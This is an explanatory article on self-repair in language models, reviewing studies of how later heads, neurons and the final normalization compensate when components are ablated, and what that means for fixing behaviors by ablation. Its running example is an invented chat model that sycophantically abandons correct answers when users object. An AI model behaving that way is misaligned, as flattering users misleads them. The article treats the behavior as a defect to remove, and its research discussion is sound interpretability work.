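# Self-repair in language models and what it means for fixing behavior by ablation

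## What does it mean to ablate part of a language model in order to fix it?

Ablating part of a neural network means disabling it while the network runs. A researcher replaces the part's output with something uninformative, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the result with that of an unmodified run. Ablation resembles lesion studies in neuroscience and has become a standard way to find out what the parts of a language model do. A developer who has traced an unwanted behavior to one part of a model can also use ablation as a repair, by disabling that part permanently.

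Both uses of ablation are complicated by the fact that when one part of a language model stops contributing, later parts often change their own contributions in ways that make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, though it is disputed whether the model notices damage and mends it, as the name suggests.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If one token's logit falls by 0.5 while the others stay the same, the odds of that token drop to about 61% of what they were. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before they compare two runs.

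Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most interpretability research still uses the description of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, unless a later part of the model cancels it by adding the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts do this.

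The two kinds of parts that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each available token a weight, extracts information from those tokens' streams, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation on the current input. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, including a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A model does not have very many heads and MLP layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 in each of the models they studied, which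 had two to four billion parameters.

After the last layer comes the final normalization: the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's own size. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. The division is the one step here that is not plain addition. For any single run, though, the divisor is a known number, and with the divisor fixed at that number the logit of a token splits into a sum:

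logit = contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + … + a constant

This sum makes it possible to say that a particular head "adds 0.5 logits" to a particular word.

### Features and the remainder

Components are awkward units for anyone who wants to remove one behavior and leave the rest alone, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull these directions apart. It is a second, separate network, trained to rewrite an activation of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

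activation = constant + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + … + remainder

Each direction, together with its strength f on the current input, is a feature. The SAE computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activation's entries and sets negative results to zero, which turns the feature off. Training penalizes the size of the remainder. It also penalizes the strengths, which keeps most features off most of the time.

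In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known demonstration on a commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features therefore left up to about a third of the variance undescribed, and that portion may contain part of a behavior. Researchers outside the laboratory that built the model have since begun to use such tools too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a public collection from Google that covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

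### Ways of switching a part off

When a component is disabled, something has to replace its output, because later layers still compute with whatever is in the residual stream. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, independently drawn text.

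Zero can be a strange value for a head's output, even though it seems like the natural meaning of "off". *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that later parts of the model may never receive a zero in ordinary use, so the zero itself acts as a strong and peculiar signal. Using an average output comes closer to withholding information. A resampled output is realistic but adds noise, since each replacement text brings content of its own. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that the results varied widely from one replacement to the next, even though the average came out as intended.

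These methods also differ in how much they take away. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them all on one scale, built from pairs of statements in which one is true and the other false. At +1 a neuron has its normal activation for the current statement, at −1 it has its activation for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is midway between the two. Zero and mean ablation set the neuron to a point on this scale that depends on the prompt and that the researcher didn't choose. Two researchers who both report ablating the same neuron may therefore have removed quite different amounts of its signal.

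SAE features are usually ablated by clamping, which means holding the feature's strength at a chosen value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that responds to errors in computer code. At three times the feature's highest normal value, the model reported an error in code that had none. At minus five times that value, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced. The obvious setting for removing a behavior is zero, which is a far more ordinary value for a feature than for a head because nearly all features are at zero on any given token. The SAE itself never produces negative values. The developer must also decide whether to keep the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. If it is kept, clamping a feature at zero subtracts only that feature's share from the activation and changes nothing else at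 that point in the model.

### A measurement and a fix

Suppose a company's chat model abandons correct answers as soon as a user objects. The company links this behavior to two parts of the model. One is a middle-layer SAE feature that is active when a user disputes an answer. The other is an attention head some layers later that raises the logit of "right" after "You are". The company zero-ablates the head and clamps the feature at zero. In test conversations, the model now mostly stands by its answers. This case is invented but plausible, since Templeton and colleagues found features related to sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing them changed the model's outputs.

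The developer has used ablation both to measure the model and to fix it. In the first case, the developer ablates this head to estimate how much it contributes to this output on these prompts in the intact model, and nobody will use the disabled model afterwards. According to Ahmad and colleagues, researchers rely on inferences of this kind to find circuits (the small sets of components behind a given behavior) and to evaluate unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. When ablation is a fix, the disabled model is the product. *Circuit Breaking* is an early example of this second use. It set out to remove a behavior by cutting selected connections between components.

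A fix has to meet conditions that a measurement does not. It has to work on prompts that nobody tested and throughout long replies, where each new token is another chance for the behavior to appear. It also has to preserve the model's other abilities, which the evidence suggests is difficult when ablating whole components. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, disabled each circuit by zero ablation, and compared the effects across tasks. With one of their two search methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared across different examples of that task. Even when a measurement correctly shows that a set of components is necessary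 for a behavior, removing them may be a poor fix because many other abilities depend on them too.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The direct effect of the head in the example is what it adds to the logit of "right" by itself. McGrath and colleagues define this as the change in the logit when we change the head's output and hold everything else at its value in the intact run. The head's total effect is the change in the logit when we disable the head and let every later component recompute from the altered stream. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token, because information from earlier positions can reach the output only through an attention head that carries it across.

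One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since disabling a head removes its own contribution and may also upset parts that depend on it. In language models it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

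In their example, a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct next token. Disabling it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. The measured fall is only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes later in the model offset three fifths of the loss. If this head were in the chat model and "right" were the correct token, the developer would expect from the direct effect that the odds of "right" would drop by about 39% relative to the other tokens, but they would drop by only about 18%.

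*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) still uses the same approach, identifying repair in the Pythia, OPT and Llama models by how far the measured output is from a baseline in which nothing responds to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the divisor of the final normalization fixed at its value in the intact run. If disabling a head changes the divisor, the effect on the output therefore counts as self-repair, even when no later head or neuron has changed.

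The formula can also give a result above the original contribution or below zero. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the possibilities look like this:

| Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What happened later in the model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes made up part of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Later changes outweighed the loss |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components did worse as well |

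Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair. Breakage poses a separate problem for the developer, because it makes an ablation look more effective than the head's own contribution would justify, and the later components that now perform badly may also have served other functions.

A behavior can also survive an ablation without any self-repair. Suppose "right" leads the next most likely token by 0.8 logits, and two heads each add 0.5 to that lead. Disabling one head reduces the lead by the full 0.5, no later component changes, and the formula gives zero. But "right" is still ahead by 0.3, so a model that always picks the most likely token still gives in to the user. This is redundancy, because the remaining components were already enough to produce the behavior. A developer can find redundant heads by examining the intact model, since they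 already contribute there. A component that contributes only after an ablation may seem to do nothing beforehand, or even to work against the behavior.

The size of self-repair also doesn't identify its cause, as a toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows. The model's output is the sum of a component's signal and a later term. In one version, the later term is always the negative of the signal, so the output is zero whether or not the component works. In another, the later term is zero while the component works and supplies the full signal when the component is disabled, so the output is always the full signal. Disabling the component doesn't change the output in either version. The formula therefore gives the same self-repair for both, even though the later term cancels the signal in the first version and replaces it in the second.

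The definition suits the head in the running case better than the feature, because a head near the end of the model acts largely through what it adds to the logits. A feature in the middle acts mostly through the later components that use it, so its direct effect may be close to zero while its total effect is large. The difference between the two effects is then a poor measure of compensation. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features also have replacements that grow when the original is ablated.

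### What has the ablation removed?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect is irrelevant when disabling it changes nothing, or important but compensated for. They conclude that the component's "true effect" is unclear. The developer of the chat model has a related problem, even though the ablation did change something and the test conversations look better. The score also depends on how the rest of the model responded to the ablation, on those prompts and with that replacement value. Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablated model may hold internal values that no input could have produced, and that it can behave erratically in that state, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the mechanism the developer had in mind. If compensation is common, an ablation that looks successful may have removed the source of the behavior, or it may have blocked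 one of several routes by which the behavior reaches the output.

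## What happens when attention heads and layers are removed?

Researchers first identified self-repair in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how this model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

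The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

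### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues explained the task with a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that information to steer the last heads away from "John". Three name mover heads come at the end, two in the tenth layer and one in the eleventh. On average, they give 59% of their attention weight to the correct name, and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Two other late heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit, which reduces support for the correct answer even in the intact model.

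Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, a form of mean ablation that removes the names but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though the name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads.

With the name movers still disabled, the researchers measured the direct effects of the other heads again. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. The researchers selected eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. Only four of these behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and one of them began to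 raise it. Part of the recovery therefore came from weaker suppression of the correct answer.

These measurements show that other heads changed, but not that the behavior depended on those changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers disabled, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. On their prompts the intact logit difference was 2.57, and ablating the three name movers changed it by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The two would have been equal if the heads had contributed independently.

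Gong and colleagues also disabled the name movers while holding the heads their method had selected at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference dropped sharply. Redundancy alone would not cause this drop, because redundant heads can support the behavior with the outputs they already had. The behavior survived when only the name movers were disabled because the selected heads' outputs changed after the ablation.

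The response depends on which heads are removed. To test whether any equally severe damage would draw the same response, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose 16 that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablating them. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time after they removed the name movers, but about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, after they removed the matched sets.

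The word "backup" is misleading because these heads seem able to copy names at any time, not only when other heads fail. They probably don't copy names in these particular sentences because earlier heads already have. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw some of them copy names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names. Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that most of the heads that respond to ablation in this circuit are counterweights, which already oppose the name movers' signal in the intact model.

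Wang and colleagues tentatively suggested that the compensation came from dropout, a technique used in GPT-2's training that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. A model trained this way could learn not to rely on any one part. They left open whether compensation occurred outside the one task and model they studied.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found compensation in a very different setting. They used a model from the Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They prompted it with 1,209 factual statements missing their last part, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They ablated either all the attention heads in a layer or its entire MLP at the last token of the prompt, then recorded the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked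 first.

For most prompts and layers, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They too had expected it to be at least as large. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a token's logit and later layers use its output to add another 0.5. Ablating the layer should then lower the logit by 1.5, or by 1.0 if no later layer uses its output. The logit can fall by less than 1.0 only if the rest of the model contributes more to it once the layer is gone. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a layer that looked important by one measure often looked unimportant by the other.

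To find the source of the discrepancy, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in an intact run and again in a run with one layer ablated. Layers before the ablated one can't change, so any difference has to arise later. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the favored token. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers that lowered the token's logit in the intact run now lowered it less. The researchers named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

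They considered such examples largely anecdotal, so they ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they calculated the total compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For each layer, they fitted a line relating the compensation on each prompt to the ablated layer's direct effect on that prompt. The slope gives the share of the loss that later layers make up, and the share of variance explained shows how predictable the compensation is across prompts.

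The relationship was close only in the middle of the model and somewhat beyond it. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them is very damaging, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate. The fit was best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablation still caused a net loss. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to a token's logit reduces the token's odds by about 26%, compared with about 63% without compensation.

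The 92% figure means that the compensation after ablating layer 23 was highly predictable, not that the model recovered 92% of the loss. Layer 23 also isn't a good example of the Hydra effect in the narrow sense, because almost the entire response there came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less. Growth in later attention layers played a larger part after ablations earlier in the model.

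DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so the experiment also showed that compensation does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues found the result puzzling because the model never needs this robustness in ordinary use. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can cope without it.

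The experiment used only prompts that asked for facts, and each ablation removed a full layer of heads that may have had unrelated functions. A developer who wants to disable one head still needs to know whether removing a single head causes the same response, and whether this happens on ordinary text.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed both gaps. They took text from The Pile, a large and varied collection used to train the Pythia models, and applied resample ablation to one attention head at a time. They then recorded how the logit of the actual next token changed. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and fewer for other models, including Llama-7B.

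A typical head matters for only a small part of any text. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect tokens on which the head had little effect, so Rushing and Nanda also computed self-repair for the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. In all the model families they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens. In Pythia-1B, this included heads in the last layer. No later head or MLP can compensate for removing those heads, so some of the repair must come from the final normalization.

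The repair was usually incomplete, so disabling a head with a substantial direct effect still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the direct effect would imply. Rushing and Nanda found little other regularity. They concluded that late heads don't share a common rate of repair, such as 70%, because heads in the same model differed too much.

Results for any one head also varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. The other two showed no clear relation between what the head contributed and how much its removal hurt the prediction. One of these two often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the model compensated for its loss almost completely. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model predicted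 the correct token better without the head. Ablating single heads did not give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, although the researchers had expected it to because they thought removing a whole layer might be too drastic.

This variation makes it hard to state how much of a head's contribution self-repair restores. Dividing the repair by the direct effect gives absurd values whenever the direct effect is close to zero, and a few of these can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore gave no overall percentage comparable to McGrath and colleagues' 70%.

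It also makes an average effect a poor guide for the developer of the chat model that gives in to users. Suppose that disabling the head lowers the logit of "right" by 0.2 on average over the test conversations. The logit might fall by 0.2 in every conversation, or by 0.4 in half of them and not at all in the other half, where the model would give in as readily as before. The developer can tell these cases apart only by checking the results for individual conversations.

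Rushing and Nanda were less worried about the use of ablation to search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a search rarely misses them even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance, though it can misclassify borderline components. This is less reassuring for the developer, because a search only has to establish that a head is important, which it can do even if most of the head's contribution comes back after the ablation.

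Rushing and Nanda remarked that previous-token heads and induction heads didn't seem to be subject to self-repair. A previous-token head passes on information about the token just before the current one. An induction head uses this information to continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head raises the logit of "B". Rushing and Nanda suggested that the model may always need these functions, so particular heads perform them on every prompt. They called the observation anecdotal and gave no measurements. Their formula also suits previous-token heads poorly, because these heads, like features in the middle of a model, act largely through later components.

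Newer evidence on induction heads is mixed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports mean ablations in several models of the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the larger group they belong to, and the whole group. In four models, the five heads matter on their own, and the separate effects of ablating them and ablating the rest add up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. This is the reverse of what Gong and colleagues found for name movers and their backups. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, by contrast, appear as extreme cases of compensation, so induction heads are not exempt from it in general. The comparison doesn't separate compensation from redundancy among heads that were already active, so some of this effect could be redundancy.

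### Newer replications and the effect of model size

Up to 2024, all of these measurements were of the logit of a single next token, in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. None of the researchers disabled a head and then checked whether a behavior returned over a long reply. Replications from 2026 cover more models, but these also date from 2024 or earlier.

Some newer work uses models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chat model in the example. Ahmad and colleagues had four such models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. When they weakened the signal from these neurons, most of the later components they examined shifted in ways that partly compensated. Gong and colleagues applied their ranking method to eight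 models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the heads it selected to a known circuit improved the circuit more than adding the same number of random heads. This is indirect evidence of backups, but it covers six architecture families.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* returns to indirect objects with larger models. The researchers identified the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 Small, and disabled them by zero ablation, strongest first. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating ten of these heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. With many more heads disabled, a developer predicting the outcome from direct effects alone would have expected the model to favor the wrong name on average, but it still favored the correct one because of compensation.

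The same study compared six Pythia models, which share their training data and the order in which they saw it. Disabling the same number of heads removes different amounts in different models, so the researchers adjusted each ablation to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured the fall in the logit difference on 2,000 new prompts:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
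|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the model preferred the correct name slightly more strongly after the ablation. The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the entire loss, while the two largest recovered about a third of it. Most of this drop in recovery occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but there is only one trained model of each size, so its exact location may be an accident of these particular models.

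The result for Pythia-6.9B is also well below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of nearly the same size. The two experiments differ in task, disabled parts and replacement values, any of which could explain the gap. A repair rate measured on one behavior is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another, even between models of similar size.

As with zero ablation, repair declined with model size when the researchers rounded the selected heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way of making models cheaper to run. Rounding degrades a head without switching it off. The fraction of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, with some variation in between, and it also rose overall in OPT, a second model family. When the researchers instead disabled half of all heads at random, repair didn't decline steadily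 with size.

The rounding experiments also bear on Rushing and Nanda's warning that unnatural internal states might produce some of the self-repair. Deliberately crude rounding of ten heads in Pythia-410M reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The heads were still running, so compensation doesn't require removing a component completely. This doesn't settle the matter, because crude rounding may also produce unnatural internal states.

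Large models still respond to ablation, even though they recover less of the loss. When the researchers disabled the selected heads in Pythia-12B, the logit difference fell by 0.58. It fell by 0.88 when they also held the heads that normally respond at their intact outputs. The response was spread across more heads than in smaller models. It took 34 heads to account for at least 90% of the helpful response from attention heads in Pythia-12B, compared with one in Pythia-1B. The researchers suspect that some of the changes cancel each other when so many heads respond, but they haven't tested this. Disabling one head may remove more of its contribution to a behavior in a larger model than in a smaller one, but a developer who also wants to disable the heads that compensate for it could have to intervene on dozens of components, each of which may serve other purposes.

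## Which parts of the model produce the compensation?

An attention head that contributes more after an ablation, as in the Hydra effect, accounts for only part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda divided the self-repair on each token into three amounts:

self-repair = change in later heads + change in later MLP layers + effect of the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda measured the changes in the direct effects of heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the repair to the normalization. The normalization's share was substantial. They had expected heads and MLP layers to explain nearly all of the repair, since interpretability researchers often treat the normalization as a technicality that they can hold fixed or ignore.

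### Final normalization

The divisor in the final normalization, S, is proportional to the residual stream's length as a vector. Consider a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In these models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run side by side, so no other component reads this head's output. Ablating it should therefore lower a token's logit by exactly the head's direct effect. But the ablation also changes the length of the stream, and with it the divisor, from S to S′. Every other contribution to the logit is still there, but the model now divides it by a different number, so it changes by the factor S/S′:

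new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling raises the original logit by 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29, although no other head or neuron has changed. A 2% change in the divisor matters this much because it scales the whole logit, which is usually far larger than any one head's contribution.

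The formula produces repair only if replacing the head's output makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does, because when a head strongly favors the correct token, other components probably favor it too. The head's output then points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream and adds to its length. A replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point that way.

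They checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M that shows the effect clearly, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above one on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. The formula allows for this, since a ratio of 1.05 in the example above would turn the loss of 0.21 into a gain of about 0.2.

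Rushing and Nanda estimated the size of the effect across models by dividing the repair due to normalization by the ablated head's direct effect on each token. They again used the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they limited each result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers. They regard this average as a rough indication that the effect exists, because the limits strongly influence it. Normalization restored more than the full direct effect on many tokens, and they counted each of these as 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that the repair was complete on three tokens in ten and absent on the rest.

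The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and self-repair restores 0.3 of them, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15 logits, or half of the repair.

For the developer whose chat model gives in to users, normalization is less of a threat than it may seem from these numbers. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen the gaps between tokens but can't change their order. If disabling the head drops "right" below its closest rival, normalization can't raise it back above that rival. At a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 logits widens by 0.2, but a gap of 0.8 widens by only 0.016. The same ratio would add about 0.07 to the average logit difference of 3.56 in the indirect-object task, so normalization probably explains little of the recovery there.

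Watching only one token's logit can mislead a developer. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) recommends the margin instead, which is the token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction and compared the actual fall in the token's raw logit with the fall their contributions implied. In GPT-2 the ratio was negative, meaning the raw logit rose, as if the removal had helped the token. In some models, the raw logit and the margin gave opposite results up to 45% of the time on whether a removal had done harm.

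Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the divisor at its value in the intact run. Holding the divisor fixed works for a measurement, but a company using a repaired model every day would have to run the original model alongside it to get the old divisor.

### Erasure by neurons

McGrath and colleagues called the suppression by MLP layers in their experiment "erasure." They suggested that such layers might manage the residual stream's memory by removing content that earlier layers had written.

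Rushing and Nanda give an example of how erasure leads to self-repair. An early component adds x to a token's logit. A later component reads the early one's output and subtracts 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. The early component's direct effect is still x. If a researcher zero-ablates the early component, the later one may have nothing left to cancel, so its −0.7x disappears too. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. With the same proportion erased, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits would have a net effect of only 0.15, and ablation would remove all of it.

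This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both instead respond to something further upstream, such as the topic of the sentence, the subtraction stays in place after the ablation and the logit falls by the full x. The intact model's list of direct effects looks the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it alone how much of a head's contribution is subject to erasure.

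To find out which parts of an MLP layer do the erasing, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP compensated most and, for each token, identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Typically this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole often raised the same logit strongly. In those cases, a developer who looked only at the layer's total effect would have concluded that it supported the correct token and missed the neurons that were lowering the logit.

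A small number of neurons can do much of the repair in a given case. When researchers ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most. They also observed, without measuring it systematically, that a few top neurons often accounted for most of the layer's repair.

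Such sums can overstate how concentrated the repair is, because many other neurons also change by small amounts in both directions, and these changes largely cancel. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly respond to an ablation, while the other 40% respond slightly. In Pythia-410M, it took about 1,000 of the 4,096 neurons to account for half of the total change, counting increases and decreases alike. Not all of the repair by neurons is anti-erasure. In the three smaller models, the neurons that repaired most had typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, but in Llama-7B only the top neuron had done so on average.

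The neurons involved also change from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists, though the same ones often recurred within a single prompt. One possible reason is that different neurons suppress different groups of tokens. A developer who uses test conversations to find the erasing neurons, then disables them along with the head, may therefore miss neurons that respond in other conversations.

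Searching for these neurons by their meaning may not work either. McGrath and colleagues caution that an erasing layer may have no clear meaning related to the text, because it responds to what the model has already computed. For example, a neuron that cancels part of a signal for "right" may have no connection with users or disagreements.

### Copy suppression

Researchers understand far more about one attention head, which cancels earlier predictions, than about any of these neurons. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head, which is in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. It is one of the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had found to lower the correct name's logit. Because lowering that logit seemed to make the model worse, McDougall and colleagues looked at what the head does on ordinary web text.

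Researchers found that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In a sentence about Adobe users who chose easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head likewise lowers the logit of "Adobe" as the next word after the second "Adobe". In the sentences about Mary and John, the correct answer is a word that has already appeared, so the head makes the correct answer less likely.

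The evidence for this account comes partly from the head's weights, which don't depend on the choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a single given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the stream predicted a single given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was that same token. Both calculations are idealized, because a real stream contains much more than one prediction.

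The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the same token's logit. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, so copy suppression accounts for most of the head's function. However, they couldn't say exactly when or how strongly it would act on a given text.

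Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers makes that prediction much weaker. The negative heads then attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less, so part of the lost logit difference returns. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

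Most of the remaining compensation came from the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues concluded that these heads work by a different mechanism. They also found that the part of the residual stream that directly encodes the predicted word had little influence on self-repair, so it is still unclear exactly which signal the later heads respond to.

A copy suppression head is active on ordinary text, where ablating it makes the model's predictions worse, so it isn't a backup that exists to protect the model from damage. A developer who disabled it to make another ablation more effective would lose a useful check on repetition throughout the model's output. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces copy suppression, but they report evidence of it in models trained without dropout.

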